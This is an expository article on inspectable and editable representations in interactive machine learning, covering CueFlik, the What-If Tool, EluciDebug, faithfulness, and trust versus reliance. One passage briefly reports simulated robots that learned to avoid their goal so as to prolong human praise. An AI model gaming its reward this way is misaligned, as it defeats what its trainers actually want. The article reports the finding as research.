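# Inspectable representations in interfaces for interactive machine learning and human-AI collaboration

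## Interactive machine learning and what it means to inspect a representation

In interactive machine learning, a person builds or adjusts a model in a quick loop of giving feedback, seeing what changed, and giving more. Researchers in human-computer interaction took it up in the early 2000s so that people with no training in machine learning could make classifiers (programs that sort things into categories) for their own purposes. Early systems mostly asked people to label examples. Others let users see and change part of how the model worked, such as which words a text classifier weighed or which concepts an image classifier had detected. The same idea now extends to chatbots and AI agents, where the representation shown to the user may be a chain of written reasoning, a plan, or an estimate of who the user is.

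Inspectable representations are meant to help people judge when to believe a system and fix it when it is wrong. They may achieve either aim without the other. Seeing how a system works may make people trust it more in general, including when it is mistaken. People may also make confident corrections that worsen the output.

### The loop

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) described a cycle of training, viewing and correcting, and a tool called Crayons built around it. A Crayons user paints a few brushstrokes on a photograph to mark some pixels as foreground (a hand, say) and others as background. The tool trains a classifier on those strokes and immediately divides the whole image into foreground and background. The user looks for places where the division is wrong, typically the edges of the hand, and paints there.

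*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of interactive machine learning systems, describes their model updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one particular respect, and only slightly. It contrasts this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. The specialists computed a grouping, met the biochemists, noted objections such as "this cluster is too small", retuned the algorithm and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. This was so slow that the specialists eventually wrote algorithms that let people go through many groupings in a single sitting.

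Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, compare interactive machine learning to moving an object with high or variable inertia, where one push may have no visible effect and progress takes a series of pushes. Users also change as they work. Amershi and colleagues describe students who used the Wekinator, a system for making musical instruments controlled by gesture. The students learned to give cleaner examples and sometimes adjusted their goals to what the system could do. A professional cellist learned from using it that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. A stored dataset is therefore a poor test of an interactive system, because people's input depends on the output they have just seen.

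Correcting a single output is different from changing the model. Suppose a mail filter puts a colleague's message in the junk folder and the user drags it back. If the filter stores nothing, the next message like it will go to junk again. If the filter treats the drag as a new training example and updates itself, this closes the loop between user and model. In a middle case, usually called an intervention, the user changes something inside the system and the system recomputes the output. An intervention need not alter the model. For example, someone might tell a bird classifier that the beak in a photograph is not yellow, and get a new species name, without affecting any later photograph. A change to the model also affects cases the user has never looked at, and can make those outputs better or worse.

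### Inspectable, faithful, editable

The beak in that example is part of an intermediate representation, meaning anything a system computes or writes between its input and its final output. A more everyday example is a mail filter, which in its simplest form adds up word weights. Suppose "winner" counts +2.0, "transfer" +1.5 and "meeting" −1.0, and any message scoring above 2 goes to junk. A message with all three words scores 2.5, so it goes to junk. If a panel beside the message lists the words and their weights, a user who works in a bank can see that "transfer" counts too heavily and cut its weight to 0.5. The score drops to 1.5 and the message moves to the inbox, as will some others that mention transfers.

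Amershi and colleagues describe a 2011 system by Kulesza and colleagues that let users ask why a text classifier had filed an item under one topic and not another. The system displayed a bar graph showing, for instance, that the word "job" counted more towards news than towards résumés, and users could adjust the bars. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them hit obstacles. They struggled to choose which of thousands of words to change, and to understand why changing one word shifted predictions for seemingly unrelated items.

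The filter's panel has three properties that are easy to confuse. It is *inspectable* because its intended users can read and check it, *faithful* because it reflects what actually produces the output, and *editable* because users can change it and the change carries through to the output. A filter that only adds up words can have all three with little extra work, but other designs can easily have one without the others.

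A neural network that relies mainly on the sender's address and the time of sending could replace the word-adder, with a second program listing whichever words a reader would find suspicious. The panel would look the same and be just as readable, but it would no longer be faithful. A printout of every number inside the network would be perfectly accurate, but no user could read it. Without its controls, the original word panel would still be inspectable and faithful, but not editable.

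It is easy to build a display that users can edit but that isn't faithful. Suppose the user deletes "transfer" from the invented list and the software, without telling the user, adds a rule to deliver any mail containing that word. The output changes as the user wanted, even though the word played no part in the original decision. A successful edit is therefore some evidence that a display is faithful, but not proof.

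The invented list does have plausibility, the term Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that neither human judgement nor improved user performance can establish faithfulness. To illustrate the second point, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would soon perform better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would not reflect how the system reached any answer.

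More direct tests include erasure, which deletes the words that the panel ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, or the lowest-ranked words to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests make their own assumptions (here, that each word contributes independently) and that any readable summary loses information. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful a display is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Testing faithfulness remains an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

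### Activations and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, its activations, rather than a list of words that an interface could display. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such a list as the coordinates of a point. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, several thousand locate one in a space that nobody can picture but that still has distances and directions. A trait corresponds to a direction if points further along that direction represent more of the trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found such a direction in three language models. They had each model answer the same questions as its usual helpful self and in the roles of characters from a list of 275, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted the average for the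 characters from the average for the default. The result is a list of numbers, *φ*, that can be used to measure or change the trait. Multiplying *φ* entry by entry with the activations *h* of a new response and adding up the products gives a single number, *φ·h*, which measures the trait in that response. Adding a multiple of *φ* to the activations while the model runs changes the trait, which is known as steering. When Lu and colleagues steered the models slightly away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily.

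Labelling that single number lets a user read it, and steering lets the user change it. How faithfully the number reflects a trait depends on the trait and the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness differs with the character the model is playing, so a gauge built on the default character may work less well when the model is playing a different one.

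### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting or overriding it. Lee and See (2004) drew this distinction for autopilots and industrial controls in *Trust in Automation*. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it alone, since an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative.

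People do damage both by over-relying on a system (accepting its output when it is wrong) and by under-relying on it (rejecting its output when it is right). Lee and See give an example of each. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

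Calibrated trust means trusting the system when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong, which is demanding because it applies case by case. Lee and See use "calibration" more loosely, for a match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities, and "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A person can have the right overall level of trust and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

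Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. Ana accepts all ten answers. Ben has a feeling that the model is right about 80% of the time, so he picks two answers at random and reverses them. Chloe reverses only the two wrong ones.

| | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (of 2) | Right answers rejected (of 8) | Final score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
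| Ben (average) | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Chloe | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Ben's score follows from a formula in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) for people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right with probability *p* and the person accepts a share *a* of its answers, the expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). With both at 0.8, that is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. On a single run he will most likely score 6 out of 10, because 28 of the 45 pairs of answers he could reject contain two correct answers.

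If asked how much they trust the model, Ben and Chloe might both say "about 80%", which is exactly right. Both also accepted eight answers, yet their scores differ by more than three points on average. An interface that persuaded Ben to behave like Ana would raise his trust, and his score would rise from 6.8 to 8. If it persuaded Chloe to do the same, her trust would also rise, but her score would fall from 10 to 8. We therefore can't tell from a rise in average trust whether scores improved.

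Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither rate measures whether the advice people followed was right. Final accuracy is a better measure, but it can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% with a model that is right 70% of the time. One helps people choose which answers to reject, and acceptance falls from 50% to 30%. The other only raises acceptance, to 90%, and all the answers people still reject are correct. To tell these apart, a study has to report separately what people did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

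### How studies compare interfaces

In a between-subjects study, each participant uses one version of an interface, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects study, each participant uses several versions, and researchers compare each person's results across versions. The within-subjects design needs fewer people because differences in skill between participants largely cancel out, but whatever someone learns from the first version carries over to the second. Researchers usually vary the order to spread that effect across the versions. The carry-over can be severe when an interface is meant to change a person's mental model, their idea of how the system works, because participants can't unlearn an explanation they have already seen.

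Reliance is hard to measure when a person and the model give the same answer, because the person may have followed the model or reached the answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for that reason. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review (20 of 22) therefore had people answer first, see the advice, and then answer again. This design is somewhat less realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no independent first answer, and that people may cling to a guess once they have made it. Researchers can instead use a separate group that never saw the AI to estimate what people would have answered without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods.

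A comparison group with no AI is useful because it shows whether the assistance improves people's performance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of presenting an AI fact-checking assistant against such a baseline. Showing people only the evidence it had gathered, along with search results, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on items where the assistant's own verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Other presentations helped most when the verdict was right but harmed most when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

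To find out what an editable display contributes, a study needs two more groups. One sees only the model's answer, which separates the effect of the display from the effect of having advice at all. The other sees the full display but cannot change it. If a study leaves out this second group and people with the editable version do better, the benefit may have come entirely from reading the display. Even with that group included, some of the gain may come from spending longer on each case, because editing takes time.

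Another benchmark is the model's score on its own, which can be measured without participants. Schoeffer and colleagues reserve the word "complementarity" for results that beat this score. Of the three people with the ten questions, Ana matches the model's score, Ben usually lowers it, and only Chloe reliably raises it.

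## What research on interactive machine learning says about interface design

Most advice on designing these interfaces comes from systems that people train by example. Dudley and Kristensson gathered it in a 2018 review of work on text, images, sound, gestures and spreadsheets. Some of the advice rests on experiments and some on the reviewers' own judgement. The difference matters because several sensible ideas had no effect or made things worse when researchers tested them with users.

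### The parts of an interface

Dudley and Kristensson divide an interface into four elements, all of which could appear in the mail filter described earlier. *Sample review* shows the user individual outputs, such as the messages the filter has just sent to junk. *Feedback assignment* lets the user respond, by dragging a message back to the inbox or marking a word as harmless. *Model inspection* shows the state of the whole model, for example its word weights or the share of messages it sorts correctly. *Task overview* shows how the job is going and whether more corrections are worth the effort. Elements can be combined on the screen, as in Crayons, where sample review and feedback assignment share one picture.

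Users can also change a model through the display they use to inspect it. Amershi and colleagues' 2014 survey describes ManiMatrix, which displays a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a model puts items of each true category into each predicted one. If a user minds losing real mail more than seeing some junk, they can click an arrow on the cell that counts real mail classified as junk, and the program recalculates the boundary between the categories. It then colours every cell whose count changed, so the user can see how much extra junk the change lets in. In a user study, machine-learning novices adjusted a classifier quickly this way.

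Experimental systems usually leave out the task overview because the researchers set a time limit, so participants never have to decide when to stop. Users outside the laboratory do have to decide, and one speech transcription system in the review lets them choose an acceptable error rate, which determines how many doubtful words it gives them to check.

### Six principles and their support

The review's six principles are to make goals and constraints explicit, help users understand the model's uncertainty, capture intent rather than input, represent the data effectively, promote rich interaction, and engage the user.

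Good evidence supports designing interfaces to capture what people intend rather than just what they input. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake by rewarding or punishing what it had just done. The researchers told participants that they could not guide the robot's next action, but people tried anyway, for instance by rewarding an empty bowl that they wanted the robot to pick up. The robot learned significantly better when the researchers changed the software to treat such rewards as guidance. People also praise more than they criticise, which can backfire if the software treats praise only as reward to be maximised. Many such programs learned to avoid the goal because reaching it ended the session and therefore the praise.

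An interface that guesses what the user intends can guess wrong. ReGroup, a tool for building groups of contacts, treats a name that the user skips as an example of someone who doesn't belong. This saves the user work, but Dudley and Kristensson warn that a skipped item is not necessarily a counterexample. The user may not have noticed the name.

The evidence on showing uncertainty is less encouraging. BrainCel, a spreadsheet with built-in machine learning, uses colour to show how confident it is in each prediction. When other researchers coloured the words a speech recogniser was unsure of, users did no better. In two labelling studies that Amershi and colleagues describe, people labelled most accurately when they saw some context and the system's guess, but not how unsure it was. Showing uncertainty ought to help people calibrate their trust, so these results may reflect the difficulty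 of using probabilities more than a lack of need for them. A study of probability problems in the 2018 review found that people did better when the text accompanying a diagram contained no numbers.

The recommendation to make goals explicit rests mainly on judgement. Dudley and Kristensson hypothesise that doing so helps, and say researchers should investigate it. In the closest experiment, people taught a program to recognise facial expressions with the help of written tips, such as to vary the angry faces as much as possible. The tips improved their teaching, but they covered method and did not state the goal.

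Most of the evidence on engagement is about how much effort users put in. A system for writing restaurant reviews displays its prediction of what the writer has said about food, service and price, and seeing a wrong prediction motivated writers to correct it. Users of the film site MovieLens rated more films after learning how their ratings helped others. Neither finding shows that the model became more accurate.

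A common design for effective representation highlights the words that led to a text classifier's decision. Researchers expect this to speed up checking, though the review presents that as a hypothesis. Gesture Script is an example of rich interaction. A user can specify that an arrow consists of a line and a triangular head, and the program generates more training examples from that description. Richer input can also be quicker. In one study, people took up to five times as long to label a document as to label a word. A series of experiments on one image search program provides the most direct tests of how to show a learned concept and which controls to add.

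### CueFlik

CueFlik reorders image search results by a visual quality that the user teaches it, such as "scenic" or "product photo". The user drags in some images that fit and some that don't. The program measures several distances between images, based on colour, edges, shape and texture, and learns weights for them that bring images with the same label close together and push the two groups apart. It then gives each new image a score of 1 − *d*ₚ/(*d*ₚ + *d*ₙ), where *d*ₚ is the distance to the nearest fitting example and *d*ₙ is the distance to the nearest rejected one. An image at distance 2 from the nearest fitting example and 6 from the nearest rejected one scores 0.75.

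In *CueFlik*, Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) thought it inappropriate to ask users to set the weights themselves. Users instead judge the learned concept by how it orders the images, so the designers had to decide how much of that order to show.

In one study, 12 people trained concepts with six versions of the interface. Three versions showed the full ranking of about 1,000 images, and three showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Each participant had a printed sheet of ten target images and up to two and a half minutes to teach the program what they had in common. The program hid those ten images from the results and measured the quality of the new rule by how far it moved them up the ranking. People produced better rules, from fewer examples and in less time, when they saw only the best and worst matches. All three differences were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.044 for quality,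 0.013 for examples and 0.024 for time, where p is the chance of a difference at least that large if the displays were equally good). The result for quality is the least secure, because its p-value is just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 and the study had only 12 participants.

Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking drew people to the middle, where the program was unsure, and that people kept adding examples to fix small inconsistencies they found there. Those examples were hard to classify and may have led the program to give weight to irrelevant features. The experiment did not test this explanation. It also changed two things at once, because the best and worst matches were fewer than the full set and the program was more certain about them.

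Showing fewer images can help, but it also matters which ones people see. In a later experiment with 20 people, every version of the interface showed 42 images that the program would accept and 42 that it would reject. One version showed the images the program was most certain about, while the others showed a varied selection meant to represent the whole range. With the varied selections, people's final concepts ranked the target images at 178 on average, compared with 223 with the most certain images (lower is better). People also spent longer with the varied selections, 197 seconds instead of 176.

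The same experiment measured how much people worsened their results by continuing too long. With the varied selections, they came within 5% of their best result after 108 seconds, at an average rank of 128, then spent another 89 seconds making the rank about 50 places worse. With the most certain images, they made it 74 places worse in 56 seconds.

*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) reports a third CueFlik experiment, which tested two ways to help people revisit their earlier work. People used revision tools, such as undo and the removal of examples, in 68% of the tasks where they had them, and ended with better concepts in the same amount of time. One participant compared working without these tools to typing without a backspace key. The experiment also tested a history of recent versions with a graph of each one's estimated reliability.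 With the history, people took more time and more actions but did not produce better concepts. Some focused on raising the estimate in the graph and stopped looking at the images.

The graph measured reliability by leaving out each of the user's examples in turn and checking whether the program could predict it correctly from the rest. This standard method tests the concept only on images the user chose, so a user could raise the score by adding easy examples that teach the program little. In this experiment the benefit came from being able to undo, although Dudley and Kristensson describe the history display as useful guidance for non-experts. Even with undo, people tended to stop some way past their best version.

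### Instant updates that confused people

Fast feedback is central to interactive machine learning, but *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where making everything on the screen respond at once caused problems. The tool lets people examine a trained model without writing code, mainly by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. In one example, a neural network predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 moves the score from 0.336 to 0.991 and reverses the prediction.

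Another part of the tool has sliders for the threshold, the minimum score that counts as a yes. In an early version, moving a slider immediately rearranged all the data points in a picture beside it. Users found the constant movement and the delay it caused confusing, even though designers usually consider such tight links good practice. Wexler and colleagues replaced the picture with confusion matrices and curves of error rates, which users much preferred.

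The replacements still update instantly, so this is not evidence against fast feedback in general. A few numbers changing in fixed places are easier to follow than hundreds of moving dots. The evidence is also informal, since it comes from user comments over 15 months of development, and nobody tested whether the movement or the delay was the main problem.

### Representations that both sides can change

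The What-If Tool treats a model as a black box. Users can change the inputs and the decision threshold, but nothing in between, so the tool works with almost any model. One researcher using it noticed that changing a certain feature never altered the prediction, and traced this to a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model. But the tool gives users no way to correct a step in the model's reasoning.

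Jeffrey Heer, a data visualisation researcher, has argued for interfaces in which people and software work on the same material. *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018) describes problems with both automation and user control. Automation can be inaccurate, and it can lead people to lose critical engagement and expertise. Users who take control may give ambiguous instructions, make mistakes, struggle with large amounts of data, and give too much weight to the part they can see. His 2019 paper, "Agency plus automation", proposes shared representations as a way to combine automation and user control. In Andy Matuschak's summary, either the person or the machine can create such a representation, the person can adapt it, and the system can interpret the result.

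Suppose a spreadsheet program shows the step it proposes for tidying a column of names, "split at the comma", and the user changes it to "split at the last space". The program can run the edited step on the whole column and use it to make better suggestions later. If it had shown only the tidied column, the user would have had to fix the cells one at a time, and the program would have had to infer the rule from those fixes.

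Software that already works in readable steps is easy to inspect and interact with. Neural networks don't work this way, and Dudley and Kristensson wrote in 2018 that they offered no clear way to support inspection or interaction. Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, proposed building a readable step into the network. They call this step a hook and compare it to a railway lever. If a track divides and later rejoins, a person may know where a train will end up without knowing which branch it will take. A visible lever shows the branch and lets the person choose it.

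Their example is a program that summarises documents, where the hook is a decision about which parts of the document are worth including. If *x* is the document, *y* the next word of the summary and *z* the decision, the probability of the next word becomes

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) · *p*(*z* | *x*),

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. (The full version also takes account of the words already written.) One network estimates *p*(*z* | *x*), how likely each decision is, and another estimates *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), the next word given that decision. Say the first network gives a 70% chance that a sentence about polar ice is worth including. If the probability of "ice" as the next word is 0.2 when the sentence is in and 0.01 when it is out, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143. A user who rules the sentence out replaces the 70% with zero, and the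 probability of "ice" drops to 0.01.

In the prototype, the document appears on the left and the summary on the right. Gehrmann and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Anna, summarising an article about water on Mars. She first selects the whole article, which the program marks in blue, and asks for three sentences. Red underlines then show which parts of the article those sentences cover. She asks for a fourth sentence, dislikes it, deletes it, and deselects the passage that contributed most to it. She prefers the program's next attempt. She types "the water is", has the program finish the sentence, and corrects a verb by hand. The red underlines update to match. Finally, she selects a passage that the summary doesn't cover and asks for a sentence about it.

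The blue and red marks look alike, but only the blue ones control the summariser. Every word in the article has a switch, and the summariser can copy a word only if its switch is on. This control is incomplete, because the summariser can also produce words without copying them, so some deselected content could still appear in the summary. The red marks come from a separate model that estimates which parts of the article a given summary used. They therefore also work on sentences Anna wrote herself, but they don't record what the summariser did. The first version of this model was accurate but uninformative on screen, and the team retrained it until its output matched human intuition. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that match is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

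New text appears only when the user presses a button, since an automatic change could overwrite something the user wanted to keep. The red underlines refresh automatically because they don't change the summary.

Gehrmann and colleagues report no user study, so the prototype shows that such an interface is possible but not that it helps people write better summaries. They built only one hook because each additional one makes a network harder to train, may weaken its performance, and gives users one more thing to deal with. The hook they built improved the program's summaries even with no user involved. The approach also needs someone to read and respond to each output, which rules it out for very large amounts of data.

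### The price of involving people

The most obvious drawback of interactive machine learning is that it demands people's attention. In active learning, the program chooses which examples a person labels, usually those with the most uncertain predictions. In principle, this reduces the number of labels needed, but people who taught a robot this way found its constant questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. Amershi and colleagues report that the robot learned just as fast when it asked questions only at the teacher's invitation, and that people preferred this version.

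People's labels also change over time. When participants in one study labelled the same websites twice, four weeks apart, only 81% of their labels matched. A program that treats every label as final will learn these inconsistencies. Giving people a more structured way to sort the websites made their labels more consistent.

People sometimes benefit from more information about a system. Those who sat through a 15-minute tutorial on how a music recommender worked responded well to the tutorial, and those who learned more about the system were more satisfied with its recommendations. Dudley and Kristensson conclude from related work that detailed explanations are useful if people can use what they learn to get better results. On this view, a display can overload people by giving them information they can't use, as well as by being too long. Satisfaction is still a poor guide to quality, because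 people may feel more in control of a model they are making worse.

Users can make a model worse by overfitting it, which means matching it so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones. EnsembleMatrix lets users combine several classifiers by dragging a point to change how much each one counts. In a one-hour session, users matched the best published results on the same data. But the combination that scored highest on the training data was overfitted and did not do well on the test data. Specialists guard against this by setting some data aside for testing. An interface for non-specialists would have to set that data aside for them and show the test result without encouraging them to tune the model to it.

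Later reviews have given explanations a larger role. A 2023 overview by Teso and colleagues covers systems in which people correct the model's explanation as well as its answer. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "wolf" but highlights the snow behind the animal. Confirming the label wouldn't fix this mistake, but marking the snow as irrelevant can, if the training method then penalises the model for relying on it. Such corrections extend the idea of editing word weights in EluciDebug, a text classifier from 2015, to models whose workings are harder to display. They also make it more important that explanations are faithful. If the highlighted snow played no part in the decision, the user's correction addresses a mistake the model wasn't making and leaves the real one in place.

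## The EluciDebug text classifier and its editable word weights

EluciDebug looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. A classifier predicts which folder each new message belongs in. When the user selects a message, one panel explains the prediction. Another lists every word the classifier uses, with bars that the user can drag to make a word count for more or less. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) calls this approach explanatory debugging. The program explains how it reached a prediction, and the user can correct both the prediction and the reasons for it.

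They give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants email from her colleague Bob to go to her sports folder if it mentions hockey, to her project folder if it concerns their work, and otherwise to a folder for Bob. If she moves one of his hockey messages to the sports folder, the program can't determine whether she did so because of Bob or because of hockey. She can make the reason clear by adding "hockey" to the sports folder's words. She also doesn't have to file dozens of examples first, which could take until after the hockey season.

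### The principles and the studies behind them

Three of the principles concern explanations, which should be sound, complete and not overwhelming. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the model, so describing a neural network as if it were a simple decision tree is unsound. This is close to what "faithful" means here. An explanation is complete if it leaves nothing out, so a list of the ten most important words is incomplete when the model uses 10,000.

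The distinction comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), in which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues showed 17 people different explanations of the same music recommender. The recommender chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed some of the real trees. Others showed a single tree that imitated the vote, or just one question, such as whether the song was danceable enough. The explanations also varied in how much of the rest of the process they covered, such as how the recommender found listeners with similar tastes.

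The four people who saw the soundest and most complete version earned three of the four best scores for understanding. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations all came from people who saw the complete version with only one question per song. They correctly doubted its accuracy but wrongly thought it left a lot out. Soundness alone helped little, since people who saw real trees but not much else had some of the worst scores. With only four or five people per version, the study is better evidence for combining soundness and completeness than for either one separately.

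The 2015 paper also supports soundness by citing a link between how well people understand a system and how well they can control it. The study it cites, *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), found a narrower link among 62 people who used a music recommender for five days. About half of them first had an extra 15-minute lesson on how it worked. The lesson improved their understanding, but people who understood the recommender better were not significantly more satisfied with its playlists. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender was worth the effort, though this accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their answers. People who didn't get the extra lesson became more confident that they understood the recommender, from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, but their test scores did not significantly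 change.

The warning against overwhelming people has firmer support. The system described earlier from *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) had bars for about 6,000 words. In the study, 22 students worked in pairs for 40 minutes, sorting a company's mail into five folders. The average pair filed 16 messages and ran into 29 obstacles. Of the obstacles, 40% involved trouble choosing what to change, and 28% involved trouble working out how changes had affected the predictions. EluciDebug therefore starts with only the ten words that best separate the two topics. In the team's tests, the classifier did no better with 50 words.

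The remaining four principles are about corrections. They should be *actionable*, meaning that people can make them in the explanation itself. EluciDebug only partly achieves this, because users can edit the word list but not the panel that explains an individual message. Corrections should be *reversible*, so the word list has unlimited undo. The program should always *honour* them. An earlier prototype blended the user's weight for a word with its own estimate, which frustrated users because it seemed to disobey them. The effects of corrections should be *visible in small steps*. EluciDebug marks each rise or fall in confidence with a green or red arrow, and puts a grey background behind any message whose predicted folder has just changed.

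A program that applies every user correction will also apply the mistaken ones. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) tested this approach in *Explanatory Debugging* using AutoCoder, a program that helps researchers label passages in transcripts. Users could correct a label and point out the words or punctuation that justified it. The 74 participants each tried two of four versions. The researchers compared classifiers that learned from users' labels and reasons with classifiers that learned from the labels alone. The reasons significantly improved accuracy in only one version, by 18% on average, and individual results in that version ranged from 33% worse to 204% better.

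That version added a pie chart of the program's confidence in each label and a bar comparing how often the user and the program had applied each one. A version with these displays and more detail about the rules brought no significant improvement, possibly because its screen was too crowded. The displays also influenced people's judgement. One participant said the pie chart helped when they were undecided, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. This may be a sign of over-reliance, but the study did not report how often people accepted wrong labels.

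### From the formula to the screen

EluciDebug uses a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how likely a message would be if it belonged to each folder. For a message *d* and a folder *c*, the probability that the message belongs there is

Pr(*c* | *d*) = Pr(*c*) · Pr(*d* | *c*) / Pr(*d*).

Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of the messages that the user has already filed. Pr(*d*) is the same for every folder, so it doesn't affect which folder the classifier chooses. To get Pr(*d* | *c*), the classifier multiplies the probabilities of the words in the message, counting a word twice if it appears twice. This is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, as if seeing "Stanley" in a message didn't make "Cup" more likely.

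The probability of a word *w* in a folder is

Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*s* + *F*) / (*S* + *T*),

where *F* is the number of times the word appears in the folder's filed messages and *T* is the total for all the words in the vocabulary. The smoothing term *s*, usually 1, is a number of imaginary extra appearances, and *S* is the sum of these terms over the whole vocabulary. Without smoothing, a single word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce the probability of the whole message to zero.

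Suppose the vocabulary has 10 words and each folder contains 40 word occurrences. "Stanley" appears four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10 for hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 0.02 for baseball, a ratio of 5.

The explanation panel turns such ratios into a word cloud. Words with larger ratios appear larger, and each word is blue if it counts towards hockey or green if it counts towards baseball. If "stanley" appears twice in a message, its ratio becomes 5 × 5 = 25 and the word grows. Below the cloud, a bar chart of folder sizes represents Pr(*c*). Together, the cloud and chart cover everything in the formula that can affect the choice of folder. The bottom of the panel combines them into the program's confidence in its prediction.

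The word list shows a pair of bars for each word, one per folder, with a black line marking the probability that the classifier calculated from the filed messages. Dragging a bar upwards increases *s* for that word in that folder. If a user raises "stanley" for hockey until *s* goes from 1 to 6, as if the word had appeared five more times in hockey messages, the top of the fraction becomes 6 + 4 = 10. The bottom grows by five, to 55, because *S* includes the new value. The table shows the effect on a message that contains "stanley" and "inning" once each, where "inning" has appeared six times in baseball messages and never in hockey ones. The folders are the same size.

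| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "stanley" in hockey | 5/50 = 0.10 | 10/55 ≈ 0.182 |
| "stanley" in baseball | 1/50 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "inning" in hockey | 1/50 = 0.02 | 1/55 ≈ 0.018 |
| "inning" in baseball | 7/50 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Probability that the message is about hockey | 42% | 54% |

The edit moves the message from baseball to hockey. It also slightly lowers the probability of every other word in the hockey folder, including "inning", because a folder's word probabilities must add up to one. Other messages containing "stanley" become more likely to go to hockey, including any that belong in baseball.

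With a fixed *s*, the edit would weaken as the user filed more mail. If all the counts in the hockey folder doubled, the probability of "stanley" would drop to (6 + 8) / (15 + 80) ≈ 0.147. EluciDebug prevents this by scaling the smoothing terms along with the counts. In this example, *s* becomes 12 and *S* becomes 30, so the probability stays at 20/110 ≈ 0.182.

Users can also remove words or add new ones. As they type a new word, the program shows how many messages contain it, which helps them avoid adding words that would rarely matter.

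### What happened when people used it

In a between-subjects experiment, 40 people used EluciDebug and 37 used a version with no explanations or word controls, in which they could only file messages into folders. No participant had more than introductory programming experience. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball, which share words such as "player" and "team". Each folder started with five messages, and another 1,185 were unlabeled. After a short tutorial and three minutes of practice on other topics, participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

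Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages predicted for a topic that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging to a topic that the program finds). The figures below are averages.

| | Filing only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 182 | 47 |
| Words added | – | 34.5 |
| Words removed | – | 8.2 |
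| Word weights adjusted | – | 18.3 |
| Gain in F1 per correction | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 of the classifier people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 after retraining on all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on the test of understanding (of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

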